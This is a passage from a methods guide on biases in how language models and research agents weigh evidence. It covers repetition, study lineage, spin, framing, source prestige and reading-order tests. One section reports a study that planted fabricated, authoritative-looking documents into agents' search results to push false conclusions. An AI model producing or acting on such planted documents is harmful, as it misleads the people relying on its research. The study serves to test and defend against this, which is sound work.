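Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for a more credible source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. The models generally preferred the version attributed to a government agency over the one from a social media user. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

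| Social media side | Average shift in preference |
| --- | --- |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |
| One table attributed to both users | 6 points |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, they still preferred the government agency, although the table still had two named sources. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and how many people it came from made little difference.

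Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their answer reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Fine-tuning one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way with and without repeats worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, fine-tuning cut the shift from 33 points to 7. All the models had to choose an answer without step-by-step reasoning, so an agent that writes out its reasons may behave differently.

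### Two papers from one trial

A second paper from the same trial is harder to handle than a copied news story because it usually contains something new. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat such a paper as a second trial. One claim they used was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The models first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial, ARISE.

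In one task, the models had to pick the addition that came from an independent study. GPT-5.5 was right in all ten calls for each of three medical claims. In a separate task, the models combined the original report with one addition and indicated whether they had found independent corroboration. GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats correctly, but it marked the second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration in all five calls for each claim.

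Krishna and colleagues later used two more claims to test an instruction to group reports by trial, given along with study identifiers. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five calls for each claim. With it, GPT-5.5 never made the error on either claim and still credited the independent trial every time. The instruction did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, which made the error in all five calls with or without it.

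The sample is very small. The main result rests on three medical claims and the grouping result on two. Repeated calls with the same input show that GPT-5.5 was consistent, but they do not add new cases.

The two tasks also had different instructions. The recognition prompt explained that a follow-up paper from the same study is not independent, but the printed prompt for combining evidence did not define "independent". GPT-5.5 may have used "independent corroboration" more loosely in the second task. In one of the original three families, stating the general rule was enough to remove the error. The different instructions make the experiment weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 cannot use a relationship it has recognised. Under either explanation, a prompt should define an independent study.

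Larger tests also found that models differ widely in how much the independence of reports affects their choices. Zhang and colleagues varied whether reports came from separate observations, using the same invented disputes in which they had distinguished event times from text order. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. In a related test, GPT-6 Sol relied entirely on the sources' past accuracy, which may explain why independence had so little effect on its choices.

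### Tests with exact answers

None of these experiments can show exactly how much a partly dependent report should count. Shao and colleagues made this possible to calculate by inventing cases in which a statement was either true or false. Two sources each produced three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly errors were correlated between reports from the same source.

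The table gives the exact number of independent reports that would count as much as three agreeing reports from one source. The last column gives the resulting confidence of a reader who starts at 50%.

| Correlation | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total value | Resulting probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent errors) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
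| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65% |

Four commercial models answered 2,976 such cases with all the probabilities stated in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in all but one or two cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, giving three pure copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna's answers stayed too close to the starting probability.

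Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies. When the reports shared a source label but had independent errors, the same instruction made Opus and Sol worse, with a typical error of about 21 percentage points, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence. Counting each source once is therefore appropriate only when its reports are copies.

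A literature review rarely states such correlations. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, the prompts described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the probabilities. Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. The models often could not have matched it because they lacked the numbers needed to calculate it. The near-perfect scores show that these models can do the arithmetic, but someone still has to find out how the reports are related.

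Training can make smaller models better at using information about which reports only pass on earlier ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two models on invented reports with prompts that included this information. After ordinary training, eight passed-on reports typically changed the Qwen model's odds by a factor of about 2.8. After training that also rewarded consistent answers, the factor was about 1.1. The models still responded to new evidence, and their errors in doing so fell by 41% to 44%.

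### Linking reports and counting studies

Grouping the reports before the model writes its conclusion is safer than relying on an instruction. Krishna and colleagues cite Cochrane's handbook, which calls for reviewers to link reports of the same study and keep the useful information from each. A reviewer or an agent can do this in four steps:

1. **Link the reports.** A shared trial registration number is the clearest evidence. If a report has none, compare the authors, locations, recruitment dates, treatments and numbers of participants. A tool called Aggregator uses records from the medical database PubMed to find papers that probably come from the same registered trial.
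2. **Group them by study.** Give every report of a study the same label, including press releases and news stories. If one paper describes two trials, give each trial its own entry. A meta-analysis should not count as a further study alongside the trials it combines.
3. **Count the studies.** Use one result per study for each outcome, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as the longest follow-up. Two papers from one trial should not enter a meta-analysis as two trials.
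4. **Keep the extra detail.** A secondary paper may contain side effects, later results or a correction. Store these under the study's label, and record any disagreement between its reports.

Similar wording is an unreliable sign that reports share a source. Metales and colleagues' text-matching detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that language models had reworded. Comparing names, dates and numbers caught 91% of one model's rewordings and wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. However, it caught just 17% of cases in which journalists had written different stories from the same source. Bara likewise found that a similarity-based method responded strongly to wording and hardly at all to whether reports shared a source.

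Grouping evidence incorrectly can give it too much or too little weight. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one document to four small models as either one record or four in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. Splitting the words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

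A search system that cuts papers into passages can lead a reviewer to count one study several times, so every passage from a paper needs the same study label. A reviewer can also mistake two similar trials by the same team for one. Liu and colleagues found that expanding a single record from 40 words to 160 increased its influence by 3 to 30 points. Keeping only the shortest report of each study could therefore give some studies less influence than they deserve.

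For the standing-desk question, the five sources reduce to two studies:

| Group | Reports | Studies | Detail to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small trial | Trial report, press release, news story | 1 | Anything in the press release or news story that the trial report omits |
| Larger trial | Trial report | 1 | How much the workers actually stood |
| Desk maker | Sales page | 0, unless it cites a further trial | References to check |

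The count is now one trial in which pain eased and one that found no difference, instead of three pages in favour and one against. Counting still treats the trials as equal, though the larger one should usually carry more weight.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell from the records whether two reports describe the same study. The reviewer can then calculate the result twice, counting the reports as one study and then as two. If the verdict changes, as in the five-study example, the reviewer should ask the authors and, if they do not reply, report both figures.

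## Judging sources by content, wording and reputation

After grouping reports by study, a reviewer should weigh each study by its design, size and results. Experiments show that models also respond to how authors describe their results and whose name appears on them.

Five features of a source can influence a model apart from the underlying data:

| Feature | Example for standing desks | Direct test on language models |
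| --- | --- | --- |
| Spin | A report of a null result stresses an "encouraging trend" | Yes, with medical abstracts |
| Gain-loss wording | "60 in 100 improved" or "40 in 100 did not" | Yes, with requests for advice |
| Authority | The name of a famous journal | Yes, with papers, news and products |
| Added statistics or quotations | A blog post adds a physiotherapist's comment | Partly, for search ranking |
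| Vividness | One worker describes finally sleeping through the night | Not separated from other features |

Spin is wording that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data warrant. Experiments on spin cannot show whether a moving anecdote outweighs statistics, because a spun abstract can be as dry as an honest one. The tests of gain-loss wording and source names do not compare anecdotes with statistics either. In the long conversations in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, the user mentioned a friend's experience but also asked for confirmation and announced a decision, so the effect of the anecdote alone is unknown.

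The evidence on the effect of adding statistics and quotations is indirect. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, cite a 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding them to a text raised its rank in AI-powered search. A higher rank makes a source easier to find but doesn't show that a model is more likely to accept its claims. Extra detail may also persuade less than expected. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, found that older models accepted a claim more readily after several paraphrases of it than after one more detailed version.

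### Spin in trial abstracts

In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They tested 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. Each original abstract oversold a treatment that had not significantly improved the main outcome. Researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin for an earlier experiment on human experts, keeping the length nearly the same and replacing the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A".

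The 22 models rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, and their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun versions. The gap was 0.71 points for the human experts, who were clinicians and cancer researchers. Every model had a larger gap than the experts did.

Even the models that scored above 80% at recognising spin were more susceptible to it than the experts. One of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, compared with an average of 67% across the models.

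The gap reflects more than wording, because the two versions sometimes reported different results. In one pair, only the rewritten abstract gave the death rates, and only the original gave the share of patients who had benefited for at least 24 weeks. Different results can justify different ratings, but the experts' ratings of the same abstracts differed much less.

Spin also carried over into summaries. The 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three models then rated the treatments from those summaries alone. Ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, depending on the rater. No people rated the summaries, but the result suggests that an agent's short notes can preserve spin after the original text has left its context window.

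The most effective prompt had the model decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer. This reduced the gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin reduced the gap to 1.94, and giving the model its own earlier answer reduced it to 2.59. A smaller gap does not prove that the ratings became more accurate, since a model that gave every treatment a 2 would have no gap.

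Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and the average gap was 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced the gap to 1.05, but the models' own labels did not help. The combined prompt was less effective than before. Models are therefore susceptible to spin outside cancer research too, though how susceptible current models are is uncertain.

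### Chances of success and chances of failure

Gain-loss wording differs from spin because its two versions give the same information. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, education or careers, and law. One version of a scenario might give an 80% chance of success, and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain".

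The recommendation changed in 32.41% of the 6,644 comparisons, but only 0.63% switched directly between "yes" and "no". The rest moved into or out of "uncertain", so a test that counted only complete reversals would have missed nearly all of the effect. When the wording went from success to failure, the most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", followed by "yes" to "uncertain". The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5 at 33%.

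In a smaller test, three models answered conversational versions of 32 scenarios several times.

| Presentation | Recommendations that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Same wording repeated | 7.12% |
| Success wording against failure wording | 34.20% |
| Same comparison, with an instruction to use the underlying probabilities | 22.83% |
| Same comparison, with both probabilities in one standard form | 6.68% |

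The standard form reduced disagreement to about the level of random variation and worked much better than the instruction. It made the advice more consistent, though not necessarily better.

These were requests for personal advice, but the remedy is easy to use in any review. For the small standing-desk trial, the record would show that pain eased in 60 of 100 workers and did not ease in 40, and it would give both counts for any comparison group.

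### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 small and mid-sized models. Each model was shown two texts with the same meaning but different source names and asked which was better. Several models consistently preferred some sources, and the larger models tended to have stronger preferences.

Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They also favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of recent citations. Others were harder to defend. Models often treated a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave it in years or as a founding date.

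In a test with real news, models chose from three articles on each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they selected. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for certain outlets, and sometimes strengthened it.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that ran live searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and rotated the results so that each item appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred some websites to others in all three kinds of search.

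A preferred website could lead a model to choose a worse match. When one item met one requirement fewer than another and the model chose only one of them, it chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time across all three areas if that item came from a preferred website and the better one came from a disfavoured website. With the websites reversed, the median was 2%. For scholarly papers alone, showing the same title and text under a preferred website instead of a disfavoured one raised the selection rate by 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

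Hiding the source weakened these preferences. In most models, the web address had far more effect than source names in the text, so a reviewer who removes a journal's name but leaves its web address does little to weaken them.

Song and colleagues also tested two possible causes. They trained three models on product choices in which one invented shop offered the better product 80% of the time. When both products were equally good, the models still chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. This suggests that a name that usually indicates the better option can influence a choice even when it provides no useful information.

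The other possible cause is missing information. When product listings omitted the price, some models inferred that a preferred shop was cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Stating that the web address had nothing to do with price barely reduced it. A reviewer should fill in a study's missing sample size or design where possible, so that the model does not infer them from the journal's name.

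### False documents that look authoritative

An agent can also adopt a false conclusion because the source looks convincing. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, built a system called MisKnow-Agent to write misleading documents for 100 research tasks. Each task had one false conclusion, which the researchers checked by hand. The documents resembled papers, blogs, news articles or social media posts, and the institutions behind them varied in apparent authority.

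The experimenters added the documents to the search results of two open research systems, each running on three models. They gave the same kinds of documents to Gemini Deep Research as local files. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

| Misleading documents | Open systems, average failure rate | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
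| Papers, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blogs, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open systems, the gap between papers and posts was larger than the gap between high and low authority. But a paper usually gives more apparent evidence than a post, so some of the difference may come from content. A language model invented the institutions, so the authority effect may reflect prestigious-sounding names more than real track records.

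The open systems never reached the false conclusions without the documents. A single document caused failure 54.7% of the time, and five documents raised this only to 58.3%. The documents' rank in the search results barely mattered, but the failure rate rose from 40.5% when they arrived before research began to 85.5% when they arrived just before the system wrote its report. This resembles a recency effect, but the system also had less opportunity to check late documents.

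Models could recognise the documents as misleading when verification was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access had all judged it misleading. Warnings and checks within the research process worked less well. In one open system, failure rates fell from 60–76% to 37–57% with an instruction to verify evidence, and to 20–58% when another agent checked the finished report. Decisive claims are therefore worth checking separately before they enter the agent's notes.

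### Arguments that change a model's position

Models also respond to arguments when the source's reputation stays the same. Triedman and Shmatikov took arguments on 107 debated issues from the encyclopedia publisher Britannica. They asked models neutral questions about the issues and included either no arguments, equal numbers for both sides, three for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four others on ten especially divisive ones.

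Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to remove historic statues. It supported removal every time when it saw only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97% of the time when it saw only arguments against. Adding one argument for the other side could have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, a US health law, harmful when it saw only arguments against the law, but did so 6.7% of the time when it also saw one favourable argument.

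Some positions hardly moved. The positions were matters of opinion, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake. The results are another reason to include the best opposing source in a literature review, but they do not show whether a model can tell a strong study from a weak one.

### How models weigh data without persuasive prose

Igoe and colleagues tested something closer to that ability. They gave models structured summaries of biological experiments, with the conditions, the measured effect and its statistical significance, and asked them to estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true. The format left little room for persuasive wording or reputation to affect the estimates.

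Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol assigned the higher probability to the supported one about 75% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probabilities themselves were less useful, because neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

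On average, supporting evidence raised the models' estimates and opposing evidence lowered them, but the changes were too large. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope, β:

justified change in log odds = β × model's change in log odds

If β is 0.5 and a model multiplies the odds by 4, the evidence justified multiplying them by only 2. The slope β was 0.13 for an untrained Qwen3 model without written reasoning and 0.89 for the best version after training. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol fell between these values.

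The models also differed from biologists about which evidence was most relevant. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way. Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to measurements of the gene in question.

When the position of one strong finding among neutral ones changed, the most accurate trained model also had the largest primacy effect, about six percentage points at even odds. A model with good overall accuracy can therefore still be influenced by the order of findings. A neutral summary also does not ensure that the model weighs the evidence correctly.

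### When a reputable source deserves more trust

A source's reputation is useful evidence about things a reader cannot check, such as whether the researchers reported their data honestly. Suppose a trial would find a benefit 80% of the time if a treatment works and 20% of the time if it does not. Suppose also that an unreliable report always claims a benefit. If r is the probability that the report is reliable, then:

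likelihood ratio = (0.8r + 1 − r) ÷ (0.2r + 1 − r)

The same reported result deserves more weight when it comes from a more reliable source. Suppose a reader starts at 50%. For a source with r = 0.95, the ratio is about 3.4 and the reader should move to 77%. For a source with r = 0.6, the ratio is about 1.7 and the reader should move to 63%.

If the reader then confirms from the raw data that both reports are accurate, the difference should disappear. Similarly, once the reader knows a study's size and design, the journal's reputation for publishing large, careful trials is not an additional reason to trust it, because that would count the same strengths twice. Reputation also needs to be relevant to the subject, and the reader should check that the document comes from the named source.

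### Turning a spun abstract into a neutral record

A reviewer can separate the data from the wording and the name in five steps:

1. Link reports of the same study while the authors' names are still visible.
2. Remove the names of the authors, institution, journal and funder, along with the web address.
3. Extract the design, sample, effect and uncertainty before reading the authors' interpretation. Write "not reported" where information is missing.
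4. Give only this record to a model in a new conversation for a first assessment.
5. Restore the names and the authors' interpretation, and change the assessment only for a stated reason.

Removing the conclusion is not enough, because spin can also appear in the results. One of the abstracts that Yun and colleagues used states that treatment A "was as effective as comparator B" before giving the figures. Its conclusion adds that the results were "slightly favoring treatment A". A neutral record of that abstract could look like this:

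| Field | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Design | Randomised, double-blind trial with two groups |
| Sample | 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had worsened after hormone treatment |
| Main outcome | Time until the cancer worsened |
| Effect | Hazard ratio 0.92; median 5.4 months with A and 3.4 months with B |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14; P = 0.43 |
| Tumour response | 17.5% in both groups |
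| Benefit for at least 24 weeks | 42.2% with A and 36.1% with B; P = 0.26 |
| Duration of response | 1.35 times as long with A; 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67 |
| Side effects | Described as well tolerated; no figures reported |
| Deaths | Not reported |

The hazard ratio compares how quickly the cancer worsened in the two groups. The estimated rate was 8% lower with treatment A, but the interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher, so a fair conclusion is that the trial found no clear difference in its main outcome. "At least as effective" is too favourable because the interval includes a worse result with A. The rewritten abstract's conclusion that A "was not more effective" is too negative because the interval also includes a worthwhile benefit.

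The longer duration of response should be recorded, but it was one of several secondary outcomes and should not replace the main result. The missing death figures, which the rewritten abstract gives as 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B, are a reason to consult the full paper.

If the restored names show that the maker of treatment A paid for the trial, the reviewer could check whether the paper omits any planned outcomes and lower the assessment if it does. A retraction notice would also justify a change, but a famous journal's name alone would not.

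## Testing whether reading order changes the conclusion

A proper test for an order effect changes only the reading order, then checks whether the conclusions differ more than they do when the same review is rerun unchanged.

### Frozen evidence first, then a swapped results page

The first test uses supplied evidence:

1. Save the full text of every source, so that an edited web page cannot alter the evidence set. Give each source a label that stays with it, such as a random code, because "Source 1" would mean something different after every shuffle.
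2. Look for wording that depends on position, such as "the study above". Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested how order affects 18 models that read text and images. They had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one collection because the wording referred to an image's position.
3. Write down the orders, the number of runs and what will count as a changed conclusion.
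4. Run each order in a new conversation with any memory feature off, and alternate between the orders. If one order runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, an unannounced model update could look like an order effect.
5. Run at least one order again with nothing changed.

The second test lets the agent search, so the tester needs to control the search tool. The tool answers the agent's first query with one of two saved results pages, which are identical except that two entries are swapped. For the standing-desk question, one page could list the press release first and the larger trial seventh, and the other could reverse them. The agent then chooses which pages to open, whether to search again and when to stop. Later searches should use a saved collection, so that the same query always returns the same results. Xiao and Yu ran their first-page swap with a search tool of this kind and set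 their outcomes and statistical rules before the main runs.

The first test measures how order affects the way the model weighs sources that are all in its context. The second measures the whole effect of rank, including its effect on which pages the agent opens and when it stops, so an agent can pass one test and fail the other.

| Supplied evidence, new order | First page, swapped ranks | Likely explanation |
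| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion stays the same | Conclusion changes | Rank affects what the agent finds, opens or keeps in its notes |
| Conclusion changes | Conclusion changes | Order affects the weighing, and perhaps the search too |
| Conclusion changes | Conclusion stays the same | The agent may open the same pages in the same order despite the swap |
| Conclusion stays the same | Conclusion stays the same | Any effect is too small for this number of runs to detect |

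### Reversed pairs, random orders and Latin squares

Four sources can be read in 24 orders, but ten can be read in 3,628,800. Trying all of those would take almost seven years at one run a minute, so a tester has to choose a few.

A reversed pair requires the fewest runs. The model reads the sources from first to last and then from last to first, which is enough to detect a simple preference for early or late sources. However, the middle sources stay near the middle in both runs, so the pair cannot detect a model that neglects them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) demonstrated a similar limit with multiple-choice questions. The study added an artificial preference for the outer options to models' scores, and combining each order with its reverse left that preference almost intact, although the same step completely cancelled a front-to-back preference.

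Random permutations (shuffled orders) move sources through the middle as well, but a small set of them can distribute sources unevenly across positions. With six random orders of ten sources, any given source has a 53% chance of never coming first. The tester should draw the orders once and reuse them for every model, as *Maya a1* (2026) did with six shuffles of 12 answer options.

A balanced Latin square removes the lopsidedness. Each row is one reading order, and each source occupies each position once:

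| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each source also comes immediately after every other source exactly once. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would balance the positions too, but A would come immediately before B in three of the four runs. If B reads differently after A, a rotation would mix that effect with the effect of position. In the square above, run 3 is also the reverse of run 1, and run 4 is the reverse of run 2. Ten sources need ten runs. With an odd number of sources, balancing the neighbours usually takes twice as many runs as there are sources.

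### The same-order baseline

The same-order baseline is the flip rate between repeated runs with nothing changed. Subtracting it gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement order adds:

excess = flip rate between different orders − same-order baseline

Paruchuri and colleagues gave two Gemini models medical questions with several passages of evidence. They tried six orders of the passages, then ran one order six times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more than one answer to 20% of the questions across the six orders, and to 11% across the six identical runs. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 21% and 15%. The difference was 9 points for Pro and 6 for Flash, less than half of each model's rate across the six orders.

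Models with similar raw flip rates can differ in how much of that rate is random variation. On other questions that required several passages, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5 changed their answers 24% and 23% of the time across six reading orders. In a separate check that repeated identical calls three times, Opus's answers differed 6% of the time and ChatGPT's 29%, so chance probably explains more of ChatGPT's flips.

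Both flip rates in the subtraction need to come from the same number of runs. A question counts as flipped if any answer differs from the others, so adding runs can raise the flip rate but never lower it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* shows how misleading an unequal comparison would be. It tested three models on multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders, and ran one of those orders twice.

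| Model | Any change across four orders | Two runs, different orders | Two runs, same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Luna was the only model with detectable excess disagreement from reordering, and the excess was 4.2 points when two runs were compared with two runs. Comparing Luna's 34.2% with its 16.8% would overstate the effect by suggesting that reordering doubles the disagreement.

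A high baseline can also hide an order effect. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised the temperature from zero, making the models pick their words more randomly, the excess from reordering evidence passages fell from about 5 points to 1.3 in both Gemini models. Random variation had already changed many of the answers that a new order would have changed, so the smaller excess doesn't mean order mattered less.

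### A worked example with 50 questions

Suppose a tester has 50 yes-or-no questions, each with a frozen set of supporting and opposing evidence. The agent answers each question twice with the supporting evidence first and once with the opposing evidence first. Its answers differ on 2 questions between the identical runs and on 9 between the two orders. The direction of those flips provides a second check.

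- Same-order baseline: 2 ÷ 50 = 4%
- Flip rate between orders: 9 ÷ 50 = 18%
- Excess: 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points

In 8 of the 9 flips, the agent agreed with whichever side it read first. In the other, it agreed with whichever side it read last. If order had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine tosses. Nine of them have exactly eight heads and one has nine. A two-sided sign test also counts results that are equally lopsided in the other direction:

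p = 2 × (9 + 1) ÷ 512 = 0.04

A split this uneven would therefore occur about 4% of the time by chance, which is reasonable evidence of a primacy effect in this agent on questions like these. But this evidence depends heavily on a single answer, since p would be 0.18 with seven flips towards the first side instead of eight. The 14-point excess is similarly uncertain, with a p value between 0.02 and 0.07 depending on whether the two questions that flipped in the identical runs also flipped when the order was reversed.

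The result does not show which order gives better answers, or which of the nine flips were due to order, since about two would be expected without any reordering. The true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%, and it could differ for another agent or for longer sources. The sign test could also miss an effect if order pushed the agent towards the first side on some questions and towards the last side on others, because the flips could balance out. Only the number of flips beyond the roughly two expected would then reveal the effect.

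Most people who commission a review have only one question, so they need several runs in each order. Suppose an agent finds a benefit from standing desks in nine of ten runs with the small trial first, and in three of ten with the larger trial first. If order had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time. One run per order is much less informative. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, variation between repeated runs on identical data accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance in a single decision, depending on the model.

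### Choosing what to measure

A tester can record four outcomes, each with its own baseline:

| Outcome | What the agent should report | Standing-desk example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | One option from a fixed list | Pain is lower, higher, about the same, or uncertain |
| Effect size | A number with a unit and a range | 0.5 points lower on a ten-point scale, range 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Stated confidence | A rating on a fixed scale | Low, moderate or high |
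| Sources cited | The studies behind the conclusion | Both trials, or only the small one |

The direction of the conclusion is usually the best main outcome, because readers will act on it. The tester should choose the main outcome in advance, since a test with four outcomes has four chances to produce a p value of 0.04 by luck.

Comparing a model's stated confidence between reading orders is useful, but it cannot replace testing whether the conclusion changes. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models how confident they were after reading medical evidence in three parts. Stated confidence of 90% implies a 10% chance of being wrong. All seven models changed their answers between orders more often than their confidence implied, by 9 to 62 percentage points.

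Comparing lists of cited sources requires a baseline from identical runs, especially when the agent runs its own searches. Pykälä and Kaski found almost no overlap between the web addresses cited in identical runs, and a median overlap of 0.12 between the organisations, products and other named things in the reports. A different reference list after a rank swap is therefore little evidence of an order effect unless the lists differ more than they do between identical runs.

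Text similarity is a poor substitute for these outcomes. "Standing desks reduce back pain" and "Standing desks do not reduce back pain" share almost all their words, and two differently worded reports can reach the same conclusion. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which the same model answered one set of questions about a paper eight times. The answers had an average similarity of 0.66, where 1 means identical, but the average was 0.92 for factual questions and 0.55 for questions that asked for an explanation. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

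Average accuracy can also hide changed conclusions, as it did for one model in the health-document test, and so can other averages. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model changed its answer on about 54% of multiple-choice questions when the options moved, whether or not it reasoned first. But with reasoning, a score for how unevenly its correct answers were spread across the positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81. Someone who looked only at that score would think reasoning had nearly solved the problem. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which training a document-scoring model to depend less on order reduced changed answers while accuracy stayed level.

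If another model labels each report's conclusion, the labeling adds its own random variation. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a model judged the same reports five times on a pass-or-fail check, and two judgements of the same report agreed only 73% of the time. Having the agent choose its conclusion from a fixed list avoids most of this problem. Otherwise, the tester should label the baseline reports the same way as the others.

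### Where identical runs diverge

A report contains many findings besides its main conclusion, and Zhai and colleagues developed a way to measure how much those vary. A language model splits each report into minimal factual statements and groups statements from different runs that mean the same thing. For any two runs, the overlap is:

overlap = items in both ÷ √(items in first run × items in second run)

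The variation score is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs of runs. If one report cites nine sources, another cites four and they share three, the overlap is 3 ÷ √(9 × 4) = 0.5. The same formula works for findings. For a single final answer, the score is the share of pairs that disagree.

In their experiment on randomness, Zhai and colleagues varied both the task and the step at which the model could choose its wording at random. The tasks were writing search queries, summarising pages and drawing inferences. The table shows the average of their published results for each step and each task.

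| Where they allowed randomness | Answers | Findings | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step only | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Second step only | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Third step only | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Writing queries | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Summarising pages | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Drawing inferences | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Early randomness had the largest effect on findings, citations, and answers. Among the tasks, drawing inferences contributed most, but the differences are small for an experiment with 20 questions.

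Findings varied more than citations, with average scores of 0.76 and 0.44. Zhai and colleagues infer that the agent found fairly consistent sources and then processed them inconsistently. That is plausible, but the reports contained about 90 findings and only six or seven citations each. Two reports can mention different details from the same papers without contradicting each other, so a high score for findings is not evidence that the conclusion changed.

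Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for a baseline. When Zhai and colleagues used a model through a company's online service, two runs at temperature zero still gave different answers 70% of the time. The average variation score fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%, when the agent had to write its notes and reasoning in fixed fields and keep only search queries that several attempts agreed on. A lower baseline also makes an order effect easier to detect.

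### Sound and flawed experiments in both orders

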